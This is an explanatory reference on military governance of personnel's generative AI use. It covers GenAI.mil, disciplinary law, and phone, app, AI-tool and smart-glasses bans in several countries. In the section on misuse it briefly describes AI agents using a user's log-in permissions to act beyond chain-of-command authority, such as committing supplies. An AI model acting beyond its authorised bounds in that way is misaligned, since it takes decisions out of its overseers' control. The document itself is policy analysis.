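# How Armed Forces Can Govern Their Personnel's Use of Generative AI

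## What armed forces have to govern and the disciplinary means they have

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a user's instructions. Members of armed forces use it to draft orders and performance reviews, condense long documents and write computer code. Some also set up AI agents, which are generative AI systems that carry out several steps by themselves, such as reading files, using other software or sending messages. Armed forces have long regulated what their members carry, write and say. They had to extend those rules when smartphones and social media made it possible to photograph and publish almost anything. Generative AI raises the same problem, but this time military leaders are supplying the tool and pressing people to use it.

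On 9 December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, its common platform for commercial AI models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent a memorandum about it the same day to service members, civilian employees and contractors (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). He told them to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", according to the Pentagon's own account of the launch (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). Some employees mistook the pop-up invitation on their screens for a cybersecurity test. The platform began with a government version of Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it in August 2026. Users need a common access card, the department's identity smart card, and a connection to its unclassified network.

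Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the widely repeated figures of 80,000 AI users in the department in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, he also said these people were using AI "every day", which is probably why some reports, such as *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), give a figure of 1.5 million daily users. Later in June, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office reported that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform (CDAO, 2026). This is a running total that includes anyone who used it only once, so it does not support the claim of 1.5 million daily users.

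Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, gives the most useful breakdown. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said 1.7 million of about 3 million people had used GenAI.mil, and he estimated that half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Within two days, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total, which is impossible unless the two counts measure different things. The starting figure of 80,000 is also uncertain. Mazol dated it to the beginning of the second Trump administration, almost a year before Michael's date, and it covers users of earlier in-house military tools. It leaves out troops who were already using public chatbots for office work, so some of the growth comes from troops moving that work to an approved system.

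(Official American pages from late 2026 may call all of this "SI", for "super intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, explains that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use that term in place of AI. The order changes no existing regulation and marks no technical advance.)

### What happens to a prompt

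A prompt is whatever a user types or uploads to a generative AI tool. The tool sends the prompt over a network to the computers that run the model, a program that has extracted statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. The model computes a likely continuation of the prompt, a fragment of a word at a time. This process does not guarantee that the reply is true, and wrong answers sound as confident as right ones.

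Many chatbots search a collection of documents before the model answers and attach passages from it to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer then depends on what the collection contains. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reports a defence official's complaint that Gemini on GenAI.mil drew by default on stored copies of web pages. The official said that a setting could turn this off but that nobody had trained users to look for it.

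Companies that run consumer chatbots can also store uploaded material, let staff review it and use it to improve the product, the security company Bitdefender warns. Gulf News' *Viral ChatGPT AI caricature trend takes over* adds that deleting content may not remove it completely. In the military platform's first weeks, users did not know who could see their prompts or how long the department would keep them.

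In an AI agent, the model's output goes to other software as well as to a reader. The model produces an instruction, such as to open a file, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The model then produces the next instruction, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The user sets the goal and may never look at the steps in between.

Michael has argued that this needs little new thinking because the rules for web browsers also apply to AI: people can search for forbidden things, and policies prohibit that. The comparison holds for improper requests to a chatbot but less well for ordinary work. A search sends out a few words and returns pages that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot takes in whole documents and returns text that the user will sign. Chatbots also give better answers to people who tell them more. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company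 builds military AI, told DefenseScoop that this is why people naturally paste in too much, including planning details and internal emails. Soldiers therefore gain more from over-sharing with a chatbot, such as a better memo, than from posting a careless photograph.

### Five kinds of misuse

The oldest problem is disclosure of protected information. In the phone era, the typical case was a photograph of a document or screen sent to friends. The AI version is a staff officer pasting a draft into a public chatbot to fix the grammar. Unlike the person sharing a photograph, the officer only wants to finish work and may not think of this as disclosure. The information need not be classified. Controlled unclassified information (CUI), for example, is US government information that law or policy requires agencies to protect. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*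 (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the department has accredited its own version of ChatGPT to handle CUI. Staff may therefore paste a paragraph of CUI into the military ChatGPT, but pasting it into the public one is a breach, and the two may look much alike on a screen.

The officer's shortcut is an example of "shadow AI", the use of AI tools for official work without the organisation's authorisation. It belongs under disclosure because it is how protected information reaches an outside company. Social media posts can be a sign of it. In 2026 millions of people posted caricatures that ChatGPT had drawn of them, many from public accounts. eSecurity Planet's *Viral AI Caricatures Highlight Shadow AI Dangers* warns that attackers can take each picture as a hint that the person who posted it probably uses a public chatbot and may have given it sensitive material. The warning is about professionals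 in general and is not based on a military case.

Personnel can reveal a location or a plan without disclosing any single item that needs protection. Operations security is the practice of denying an enemy small facts, such as locations and timings, that together reveal plans. Phones have compromised it through geotagged photographs and fitness apps that published running routes. One chatbot account's history can collect similar facts, such as requests for a cold-weather packing list, a sixty-day training schedule and a letter telling a landlord about an absence from a certain date. An uploaded selfie may show a uniform and a background and contain location data. An enemy can read a public post at once, but can learn what is in a private prompt only by stealing the account, breaching the provider or waiting for the user to publish the result. Any one prompt is therefore less dangerous than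 a post, but a unit is much less likely to find out about it.

Before image generators, a soldier who wanted to use a phone to humiliate a colleague needed a real picture, usually an intimate one that somebody had taken or stolen. A generator can make a degrading image from an ordinary portrait, so people are no longer protected by never having let anyone take an intimate picture of them. It can also fabricate events. PolitiFact found at least 11 social media accounts that mainly posted AI-made videos of American service members, many of them weeping, during the Iran war of 2026. The fake military videos had 24.9 million views in total. Creators of such material can earn money from the views, and PolitiFact's findings don't indicate that troops made the videos. The findings are evidence that convincing fakes of soldiers can spread widely, but they give little indication of how often soldiers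 make them.

Phones offer only a weak precedent, such as copying from a website, for passing off unchecked output as one's own work. The burden of paperwork makes this a strong temptation. An article in Small Wars Journal observes that counselling, awards and evaluations are among the first things overworked leaders push aside, and that handing them to a language model is an easy way out. Michael has given the larger example of an annual report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours and that a chatbot helps to draft in five. Such uses can be proper. One infantry corporal told DefenseScoop that superiors gave much praise for whole standard operating procedures the corporal had written with AI help, and insisted that users must proofread and fact-check everything. Without those checks, the documents might have looked the same. Other personnel worried about using AI for worksheets that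 assess the risks of a rifle range, and asked who would be to blame if an AI error hurt somebody.

Letting software act without authority has almost no counterpart from the phone era. A phone could upload its owner's position in the background, but it did not write to another unit on the owner's behalf. An agent with access to a captain's mailbox and files can, using whatever permissions the captain's log-in carries. Those permissions are not the same as authority in the chain of command. The system may let a captain message a supply depot when only the battalion commander may commit the stores, and a human clerk would probably know to ask first. CDAO counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in the first six months, so the scale of the problem is no longer hypothetical.

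### From an order to a court-martial

Armed forces can reprimand or dismiss people, as civilian employers can, but they can also dock their pay, demote them and lock them up. The process for using most of those powers starts with one officer's judgement.

Armed forces govern their personnel first through orders, which are a superior's instructions to particular people ("no phones in the planning room tonight"), and regulations, which are standing rules for everyone they cover. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal statute for the US forces, makes it an offence to violate a lawful general order or regulation, to disobey another lawful order that one knows of, or to be derelict in one's duties (text in the Defense Department's court-martial manual, 2015). For a general order, the prosecution need not prove that the accused had heard of it, according to Bilecki Law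 Group's *Article 92 failure to obey order or regulation*. Breaching a punitive regulation is itself a military offence, but a rule that merely offers general advice may not support a charge under that part of the article. How strongly an AI policy can be enforced therefore depends on its wording. For example, a senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that Hegseth's instruction to use AI every day did not feel compulsory, and declined to use the platform until somebody issued specific instructions.

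Administrative action is a measure outside the criminal process, such as a reprimand, removal from a post or loss of a security clearance. The mildest forms are counseling, extra instruction and the loss of a privilege. American military law does not count these corrective measures as punishment, and a commander may use them for conduct that breaks no law. They therefore suit a new technology, because much of the bad conduct will occur before any rule forbids it. Administrative action can still have serious consequences, since an intelligence analyst who loses a clearance cannot do the job.

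Non-judicial punishment is a penalty a commander imposes without a trial. The Defense Department's *Nonjudicial Punishment Procedure* reserves it for minor offences, ordinarily when corrective measures would be inadequate. A company commander can take seven days' pay from an enlisted soldier, reduce the soldier by one grade or impose fourteen days of extra duty. A commander who is a major or above can take half a month's pay for two months or impose up to 45 days of extra duty. The formal rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply. The soldier may refuse the proceeding and demand a court-martial, except when serving aboard a ship.

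Under this procedure, a superior may not set fixed penalties for a class of minor offences or order a subordinate to punish a particular case. The Pentagon therefore cannot set standard penalties for AI misuse, and two captains can punish soldiers differently for pasting the same document into an AI tool. A superior can, however, take away a subordinate's power to punish and decide such cases personally. A "minor" offence ordinarily carries a maximum of no more than one year's confinement and no dishonourable discharge. Violating a general regulation can bring two years and a dishonourable discharge, so breaching a punitive AI regulation would not be minor by that measure. But under the manual the commander decides whether an offence is minor, and also weighs the circumstances and the soldier's record. If the offence was in fact serious, the commander's punishment does not rule out a later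 court-martial for the same act.

A court-martial is a criminal trial. Under the Defense Department's *Rules for Courts-Martial*, a special court-martial can impose up to a year's confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. Only a general court-martial, the highest kind, could impose the two-year maximum for violating a general regulation. Commanders do not have to try the milder measures first. When they receive charges, they may dismiss them, pass them to another commander or send them to any court-martial they have the power to convene.

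Many GenAI.mil users are not subject to these heavier measures. The platform serves civilian employees and contractors as well as troops, and the Supreme Court has held that court-martialing civilians who work for the forces in peacetime is unconstitutional. For these users, the department has to rely on workplace discipline, contract terms and the withdrawal of access, or on the ordinary criminal courts if a disclosure is grave enough.

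Britain's system, under the Armed Forces Act 2006, is broadly similar. Disobeying a lawful command and contravening standing orders are both offences, but for standing orders the prosecution must show that the accused knew of the order or could reasonably be expected to know of it, which is more lenient than the American rule. Administrative action is also available. Instead of non-judicial punishment, Britain has summary hearings, at which the commanding officer can impose up to 28 days' detention, or 90 with a higher officer's approval. The accused can choose trial by the Court Martial instead, and can appeal against the outcome of a summary hearing to a separate court.

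### The transfer test

Armed forces have used nearly all of these powers against the misuse of phones, with mixed results. A control that worked there may still fail on generative AI, however severe the penalty, if it relied on something that was true only of phones. The transfer test is this reference's own yardstick for finding that out and comes from no military doctrine. It consists of five questions:

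1. Can someone else see the act?
2. Can it be traced to one person?
3. Can the user tell when the rule is broken?
4. Can a supervisor judge it?
5. Does the control work before the harm is done?

Visibility comes first because most military discipline depends on other people noticing violations. A sergeant can see a phone in a soldier's hand but cannot tell by looking whether the soldier is typing a prompt. To turn suspicion into a case, the unit must trace the use, which is easier on the approved platform, GenAI.mil, because users can enter it only with a personal card. A private account on a private phone may leave the unit nothing to examine.

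Users need to be able to tell when they are breaking a rule so that they can comply with it. Fairness also requires this, since American law can punish a soldier who never read the regulation. "No phones past this door" needs no interpretation, but "Check the output before you use it" does not specify how much checking is enough. Even a flat prohibition on entering CUI in public tools works only for people who recognise CUI. In December 2025, DefenseScoop's sources knew of little official guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data. By June 2026, Michael was calling the policies clearly written, with 50,000 of the tools' 1.5 million users signed up for training and others on a waiting list.

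The power to punish is of little use to a commander who cannot recognise the offence. Any officer can see what is wrong with a degrading photograph, but a fluent operations plan that cites the wrong doctrine is harder to spot, especially for a superior who knows less about the subject than the plan's author should. Timing matters most for disclosure, because a reprimand may deter the next person but cannot retrieve a prompt that has already reached an outside company. Software that blocks the public site acts before the prompt is sent.

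A rule against phones in a secure planning room passes on all five counts. People can see a phone, it belongs to someone, a sign on the door states the rule, any sergeant can apply it, and lockers outside stop the device before it records anything. A rule against using public chatbots for official work at home is clear enough to the user but does poorly on the other four. Nobody sees the act, a foreign or domestic company holds the traces, a supervisor can only guess from the style of the finished text, and any punishment comes after the information has leaked.

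## Banning devices and apps

A ban forbids people to carry or use a particular device or app. Its drafters must decide whether it covers civilians and contractors as well as troops, and whether it applies in one room, across a theatre of war, or wherever members of the force wear uniform. The force must then enforce it, for example by collecting phones at the door, searching kit or blocking websites on its network. People who break the ban may have their phones confiscated or, if they are American service members, be charged with disobeying an order. Most phone bans of the past decade were strict enough on paper, but they worked better when someone could check compliance.

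### Fitness apps and the ban of 2018

The Strava app records runs and bicycle rides by satellite positioning and lets people share them. In January 2018 observers noticed that its Global Heat Map, which showed subscribers' activity from 2015 to September 2017, could serve as a rough map of military bases. PBS's *Pentagon restricts use of fitness trackers, other location-sharing apps* explains that populated areas were bright, but Iraq and Syria showed only scattered patches, which could be soldiers exercising. Troops who jogged around a base's perimeter had traced its outline on the map. The map also revealed an American base in Niger that the public had not known about, according to Slayton (2026), in *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*.

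On 3 August 2018, US Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan prohibited the use of geolocation features in operational areas, on both private and government devices. The news site Task & Purpose noted that this included ships at sea. A Pentagon spokeswoman, Major Audricia Harris, described a broader ban: "If it is geo-location capable, you are prohibited from using that device." Read literally, her statement banned nearly every smartphone in operational areas, although the memo allowed exemptions.

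Practice drifted far from that reading. In written answers to Senator Ron Wyden, U.S. Central Command (2026), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, confirmed that its personnel may use personal smartphones in the region. A command policy of 4 December 2025 told them to turn off geolocation when they did not need it and to review their privacy settings periodically. The limits tightened with the threat level and reached their strictest on 28 February 2026, the day the Iran war began. Harris's version required soldiers to leave the device alone, whereas the December policy left them to judge when they needed geolocation. The command also conceded that switching geolocation off does not always fully disable it on commercial products.

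Compliance was poor. Slayton reports a Sky News count of more than 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites in the command's area, and Iran later attacked many of those sites. At Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, logged runs stopped in March 2026 and resumed in April, mostly close to the barracks. In July an attack on the base's housing killed three soldiers. Nobody has shown that Iran chose the target from the running data, and it could have found the barracks in other ways. But Central Command told Wyden that it had received multiple reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its people.

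France had the same problem with its nuclear missile submarines. In January 2025 the newspaper Le Monde found that crew members at the submarines' base, Île Longue, had posted their workouts under their real names. Euronews (2025) describes how gaps between one person's workouts indicated when that person was at sea. The navy called the situation "problematic" but denied that it was a major risk. A local paper had published a similar investigation in 2018, so the base had been warned. The base had largely banned smartphones, according to Yeni Şafak's *Dates of French nuclear submarine's patrols accidentally leaked through fitness app* (2025), but the crews were wearing smartwatches.

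In March 2026 Le Monde again used fitness data to locate a military target, this time the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle on its way to the eastern Mediterranean. A naval officer had recorded a seven-kilometre run on a smartwatch and posted it publicly. The reporters matched it with a satellite image from the same day and placed the ship about 100 kilometres off Turkey (Task & Purpose, *French sailor goes running, reveals flagship’s location via fitness app*, 2026). The deployment was not secret, but the post revealed the ship's position almost in real time. France already had a system in which the command sets restrictions on connected devices according to the threat. A military spokesman told the Associated Press that the run broke the guidelines and that the command was taking "appropriate measures", but did not say what they were (Newsday, 2026).

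British personnel were also careless at home. Layton, writing for the broadcaster LBC, reports the i Paper's count of nearly 520 people who had shared exercise routes from British military sites. Of these, 110 had run at Faslane, the home of the Trident submarines, since January 2026, and reporters traced one person to a particular submarine. The American ban applied only in operational areas, so a similar ban would not have covered them. Journalists found the breaches in both the French and British cases by searching public profiles, which any security officer could also have done.

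### Russia's phone law and the Makiivka strike

Russia went further than a departmental memo and passed a law. From March 2019, the law barred serving soldiers from carrying devices on duty that can record and send pictures, sound or location over the internet, though it still allowed basic phones. It also barred them from posting about themselves, their comrades or their units. Journalists had for years used soldiers' posts to trace Russian troops in Ukraine and Syria, whose presence the government denied or played down.

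Just after midnight on 1 January 2023, Ukrainian rockets hit a vocational school in Makiivka, in occupied Donetsk, where the Russian army had billeted several hundred newly mobilised men. The Russian defence ministry eventually admitted 89 deaths, and Ukraine claimed several hundred. The ministry said the main cause was that many soldiers had switched on and used their phones, despite a ban, within range of enemy weapons.

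Russian war bloggers and some politicians rejected this explanation. They asked why commanders had packed so many men into one building within rocket range, by several accounts with ammunition stored alongside, and pointed out that local informants could have reported them. Both explanations can be true. Many phones connecting to one mast on New Year's Eve would be easy to notice, though nobody outside the Ukrainian army knows how far it relied on that signal. The number of dead, however, depended on how the men were housed, which was the commanders' decision. If the men did break the ban on that scale, their officers, who lived beside them, had not enforced it, yet the ban still let the ministry blame the lower ranks.

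In 2024 the Russian parliament tightened the rule by making it a gross disciplinary offence to carry such a device in the war zone, punishable by up to ten days' arrest. Pro-war bloggers protested because units at the front were using private phones and tablets to steer drones, read maps and talk to one another. Legislators added an exception for devices that soldiers need for their duties before President Putin signed the law that August. The army had not issued enough equipment to replace the phones it wanted to ban, so the exception covered much of their important use.

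### South Korea and India loosen their rules

South Korea once had a near-total ban on phones in barracks for its conscripts, who serve about a year and a half. The defence ministry began testing limited phone use in April 2019 and made it permanent in July 2020. Conscripts may use their own phones from 6 pm to 9 pm on weekdays and from 8.30 am to 9 pm at weekends. Units hold the phones the rest of the time, and soldiers must install a security app that blocks the camera on base.

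The ministry reported that a fraction of one per cent of users broke the rules during the trial and that there was no serious damage to security. That figure is a minimum, because it counts only the people whom units caught and comes from the body that wanted the change. Whatever the true rate, the design is better than a plain ban. A sergeant can count the phones in a cabinet, and the app prevents people from taking photographs. A conscript who will get the phone back at six has less reason to smuggle in a second one, and a unit can punish a breach by withholding the phone for some days, which matters a good deal to a nineteen-year-old.

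In July 2020 the Indian Army ordered its personnel to delete 89 apps from their phones within days, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and the dating app Tinder. The navy had banned Facebook and restricted smartphones in late 2019, after police arrested sailors on suspicion of passing information to Pakistani handlers who had approached them online. An army officer, Lieutenant Colonel P.K. Choudhary, challenged the 2020 order, arguing that it cut him off from relatives abroad, but the Delhi High Court dismissed the case. In December 2025, according to Indian press reports, the army let soldiers view Instagram again provided that they did not post or comment. Commanders can see a forbidden post much more easily than they can find out whether a soldier deleted an app or just moved it to another phone.

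### Why people break phone bans

Armed forces control the phones they issue far better than the phones their members buy. A phone's advertising identifier is a unique number that apps can read and that data brokers use to join scattered location points into one person's trail. The US Air Force took four days in July 2026 to disable it across its Windows and Android devices, according to documents that Wyden and Harrigan (2026) attached to a letter to the Pentagon's inspector general. Location data from military sites remained on sale. The two legislators offered several possible reasons, including that all of it now comes from the personal phones of troops and contractors. The department had had rules on personal devices for eight years but did not know the reason, and the legislators asked the inspector general to find out.

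The length of a deployment also matters. Leaving a phone in a locker during a morning briefing is a minor inconvenience, but going without one for months can cut a soldier off from family. *US military may require some troops in Mideast to surrender cell phones* (Stewart, 2026) describes troops who rely on their phones to assure relatives that they are well. In July 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, warned in a letter that Iran was using footage to see how its strikes had gone. He wrote that Iranian forces know they fired, but not whether they missed by 50 metres or hit a crowded building. His military reason was sound, but the letter prescribed no specific steps. Two of Stewart's sources said that some troops in Jordan had been told to expect confiscation within days, while a third called it only a possibility. The fuller text in Air Force Times adds that the prospect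 alarmed families who were already reading Iranian claims of deadly strikes.

Higher rank has not made people more careful. The runner near the Charles de Gaulle was an officer who had uploaded a run every day, so anyone aboard who followed the account could see that the guidelines had little effect. A Russian submarine captain who logged runs and rides on Strava was assassinated in 2023 near the end of a regular route, and many people suspected that the killer had used the log.

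Lists of apps also go out of date. In September 2026 the investigative platform Follow the Money revealed that the travel diary Polarsteps had exposed more than 30 service members, some of them Belgian. A list of dangerous fitness apps would not have included it. According to The Brussels Times' *Sensitive data on Belgian military personnel exposed for months* (2026), the app's servers also gave out much more than its screens displayed, so a soldier could have checked every visible page without learning what others could obtain.

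### Bans on AI tools

The US Space Force was the first American service to try a general halt. In a memo of 29 September 2023, its chief technology officer, Lisa Costa, told personnel not to use web-based generative AI tools with government data unless they had specific approval. She cited data security and called the halt a strategic pause, adding that the technology would undoubtedly transform the service's work. Nicolas Chaillan, whose company sold an AI platform to the government, said the pause cut off at least 500 users. Chaillan had a commercial interest, but his complaint was fair, because the memo stopped people who were using a tool made for government as well as those pasting drafts into public chatbots.

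The Space Force's pause did not spread. The Army advised its commands in 2024 against banning generative AI outright, and by December 2025 Hegseth was ordering everyone to use it. The pause was defensible as a stopgap, since in 2023 the service had no rules for the data and few approved tools. It is unclear how much the pause changed what people did, because guardians, as the Space Force calls its members, could still open the same chatbots on their phones.

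Bans on particular foreign models are narrower. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that became popular within days. The US Navy told its members not to use it in any capacity, at work or privately. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, began blocking the website after some employees had used it. South Korea's defence ministry blocked it the following month. All three acted because the app sent prompts to servers in China, where the state can compel companies to hand over data.

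However, a product's name on a blocklist describes the danger poorly. DeepSeek also published its model, and American companies soon ran copies on their own machines. Prompts to those copies never reach China, although users might still worry about what the model was trained to leave out. A ban on "DeepSeek" therefore forbids some uses that disclose nothing to Beijing, and it misses any app that quietly passes its users' text to DeepSeek's servers under another brand. Soldiers could at least see the 89 apps on India's list on their phones. An AI product may run on another company's model, and its supplier can switch models overnight.

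Banning generative AI as a category avoids the need to list individual apps, but phone makers and software companies now build it into keyboards, search pages, email and photo editors. A soldier who taps a button to shorten an email may break the ban without noticing, and a search engine may place an AI-written summary above its results. The drafter therefore has to forbid a particular act, such as entering unit information into an unapproved service, but people nearby cannot see someone doing this.

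### The Air Force and smart glasses

The Air Force's uniform regulation of 9 January 2026 forbids airmen in uniform to wear smart glasses "with photo, video or artificial intelligence capabilities", as quoted in The Independent's *Air Force bans airmen from using smart glasses*. The same update limits phone use in uniform, including texting while walking, to emergencies and necessary official notifications, according to Air Force Times' *Wearing smart glasses in uniform jeopardizes opsec, Air Force says* (2026). Putting the smart glasses rule in the dress regulations was shrewd, because the glasses are visible and sergeants already inspect what people wear.

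The rule covers only personnel in uniform, so an airman in civilian clothes or a civilian employee could wear the glasses on the same base. The commander of the 104th Fighter Wing in Massachusetts, which was converting to the F-35 stealth fighter, therefore extended the ban to civilian staff and to troops out of uniform. Dana Thayer, the wing's chief of information protection, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force bans Meta AI glasses over OPSEC concerns* that the glasses record constantly and send the data to outside servers. Task & Purpose's *Air Force bans smart glasses for troops in uniform* notes that, according to Meta, the glasses activate on a spoken phrase, though the company also stores voice recordings until the user deletes them. The case for the ban holds even if the glasses do not record constantly, because a guard checking identity cards or a medic reading a patient's file cannot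 easily tell when they are recording, and neither can the person opposite. Thayer (2026), in *Meta AI Glasses*, argued more generally that cameras, microphones and a connection to outside AI do not belong together on a military base.

When the Air Force acted, the Army had no ban and was recording maintenance work through Meta's glasses, hoping to train an AI system to guide soldiers through vehicle repairs. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll spoke of 1,000 hours of recordings. The Navy and Marine Corps relied on broader rules about personal devices and left much to commanding officers. Then, on 17 July 2026, a service member filmed troops running for shelter during a deadly attack on Muwaffaq Salti. In the letter, Cooper identified the camera as a pair of Meta glasses and complained that the video, posted on Instagram, showed where and how the wearer had reached a bunker. The harm did not depend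 on any AI feature. The glasses let the wearer film hands-free at a moment when few people would have stopped to hold up a phone.

### Where a ban on AI is worth its cost

The argument for banning devices is strong in classified spaces, and a ban there has few drawbacks. American forces already keep phones, watches and fitness trackers out of these rooms, which also keeps out the chatbots on them. The ban does not depend on a definition of AI, so it does not need updating when a new model appears. However, it cannot stop an analyst from remembering the gist of classified material and typing it into a chatbot at home. Smart glasses also make searches harder, because some look like ordinary glasses and guards have to know what to look for.

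The main reason to ban phones in forward positions is that an enemy can use them to locate troops. The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) reported that attackers repeatedly attacked Middle Eastern mobile networks during the Iran war to track American personnel. Because this tracking works through the network, deleting apps and changing settings offers little protection, and the dependable remedy is to leave the phone behind. That would also stop the use of public chatbots at the front. But as the Russian experience shows, a ban causes problems when soldiers depend on private devices for maps, drones or translation and the army has nothing else to give them. Tracking is also not a reason to ban small AI models that run entirely on a phone with its radio off, since using them reveals no position and sends no prompts to anyone. A commander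 could still forbid this use because an enemy may capture the phone and the data stored on it.

The transfer test separates three bans that an AI policy might easily put in the same paragraph.

| Question | Smart glasses forbidden in uniform | Public chatbot blocked on the duty network | Named model forbidden on private phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone else see the act? | Usually, unless the frames look ordinary | The network can log each attempt | No |
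| Can it be traced to one person? | Yes, to the wearer | Yes, through the log-in | Rarely, unless investigators get the phone |
| Can the user tell when the rule is broken? | Yes | Yes, the page does not open | Only if the app reveals which model it uses |
| Can a supervisor judge it? | Yes, at a glance | There is nothing to judge | Hardly |
| Does it work before the harm? | If someone notices before the wearer films | Yes, on that network alone | No |

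The network block looks best in the table, but it is weak when used alone. It stops a staff officer from using a chatbot on the work network to fix a draft's grammar, but the draft is still due that afternoon and the officer has a phone. Without a substitute, the block may make matters worse by moving the draft from a network that keeps records to a phone that the unit cannot examine. A block is safer when personnel have a permitted tool for the same work, as American personnel now do for unclassified tasks with GenAI.mil.

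## Approved tools and limits on the data entered

A force that blocks public chatbots can offer its people an approved one and limit what they enter into it. The limits are needed because no approved tool is safe for every kind of information, but people will turn to other tools if the limits rule out most of their work. Armed forces have had this problem with messaging apps, because troops and officials were used to WhatsApp and Signal long before most of them had an official alternative.

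### The Pentagon's messaging problem

In March 2025 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General to look into the Defense Secretary's reported use of Signal, a commercial encrypted messaging app, for official business. The office published two reports on 2 December. One covers that incident, and the other, *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), reviews seven of the office's earlier reports, dated March 2021 to October 2024, about the use of unapproved channels for official business.

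Since 2019 a department instruction has clearly forbidden staff to put non-public information into messaging services that the department does not control, however secure those services seem. Staff may make an exception only when there is a critical mission need, no official channel is workable and the government benefits, and they must copy any official record to an official account within 20 days. The department issued at least ten policies and memoranda on these subjects from 2015 onwards, but staff kept using the services.

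US Defense Department personnel have used unauthorised apps and personal devices for several reasons. Some trusted the apps' security. When the pandemic sent people home in 2020, some turned to unauthorised video-conferencing software and their own laptops because their organisations were not ready for mass telework. At a site in Romania that moved weapons to Ukraine, the US Air Force had given its team neither the communications equipment for the job nor adequate guidance on what was classified, and the team sent official information from personal devices. Commands that worked with foreign partners found that the department's tools did not meet all their needs and that some partners struggled to use them. In an investigation of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology office, four of the director's eleven subordinates described a perception that the office used an unauthorised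 app to avoid freedom-of-information and record-keeping rules. Better equipment would have helped the team in Romania, but it would not stop people who use unauthorised apps to avoid keeping records.

By September 2025 the department had still not carried out 22 of the 48 recommendations in the seven reports. The inspector general's first new recommendation was to supply approved tools that were easy to use, worked on phones and with foreign partners, and kept official records. The department's acting chief information officer partly agreed, listing many existing systems but conceding that they did not fully meet the regional commands' need to exchange secure unclassified messages with allies. The officer also admitted that people were confused about who could approve an exception.

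The department's intelligence and security office asked every part of the department whether its leaders and staff knew the risk of unapproved apps and had training on it, and 96 per cent of those that replied said yes. The office blamed users, concluding that the problem was "not a lack of policy or awareness, but of compliance". Security representatives answered on behalf of whole organisations, so the figure is weak evidence of what an individual clerk knew. But after ten policies and memoranda, it is hard to believe that ignorance was the main cause.

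Nobody knows how common the practice is. The same office declined to measure it, arguing that it could not search private phones without consent or legal process and that a survey was unlikely to produce useful answers. Finding Signal on a government phone would prove little, since the department lets people install such apps for personal use. The office offered instead to ask supervisors two questions in 2027, but the DoD Office of Inspector General rejected this as too late and too limited.

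One follow-up inspection found that practices had improved at the headquarters that coordinates American aid to Ukraine. The headquarters had written procedures telling people which approved systems to use for each level of information, which gave them an official way to send each kind of message as well as a prohibition. The inspectors still made five more recommendations.

### Germany supplies its own messenger

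The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, went further and provided a chat app, BwMessenger. It started on 16 November 2020, according to a federal court decision reproduced by the legal database Omnilex (2025). Use is voluntary and open to all members. They may install the app on a private phone, but must first register through a service device, which links the phone to their official email address. *Mein Profil im BwMessenger einstellen*, by the forces' IT company BWI, describes it as the common solution for encrypted chat on mobile and desktop devices. The supplier, Element, reports more than 100,000 daily users in *Eine sichere Messaging-App für die Bundeswehr*. If that is right, a large share of the roughly 260,000 soldiers and civilian staff use it daily.

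Within three weeks of BwMessenger's launch, the security officer of the military counter-intelligence service forbade its own staff to use the app for official business. In May 2026, Militarnyi's *Bundeswehr Restricts Use of Personal Phones Due to Espionage Threats* reported that staff and even leaders still used private phones during the working day because they could not install ordinary messaging apps on their service phones. A July column in the public-sector newspaper Behörden Spiegel (2026) suggests that German officials keep both a secure and an insecure messenger because they can reach only other officials on the secure one and need the other for their families and everybody else.

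German hospitals had even less success getting staff to use an official messenger. gematik's *Kommunikation via Messengerapps*, a 2025 survey of 400 hospital doctors and 200 nurses, found that 59 per cent of the doctors and 41 per cent of the nurses used messaging apps at work. WhatsApp dominated, and hardly anyone used the health system's official messenger. The Bundeswehr has done much better, but nobody has published a count of its WhatsApp use before and after 2020, and BwMessenger's popularity does not show how much official talk has moved off WhatsApp.

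The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 740 Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in December 2025, lets staff use WhatsApp and Signal on official devices, but only for keeping in touch, such as telling colleagues that they are running late. This saves staff from opening a separate app for trivial messages. However, a conversation about running late for a meeting can easily turn to the meeting itself, and the user has to notice when it does.

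An approved messenger is useful only if the other person has it, but a soldier can get help with a memo from an approved chatbot even if nobody else uses it. The main reason Germans keep WhatsApp therefore does not apply to AI. Two other reasons do. The approved tool may not be available where people are working, and it may not be allowed to handle the information they are working on.

### What Marines may enter into GenAI.mil

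Before GenAI.mil, data limits differed from tool to tool. The U.S. Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* excluded personal, health, export-controlled and classified data from NIPRGPT, the service's experimental chatbot. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* listed three approved tools. NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT accepted controlled unclassified information (CUI), while a Homeland Security chatbot accepted both personal data and CUI, except CUI with special designations.

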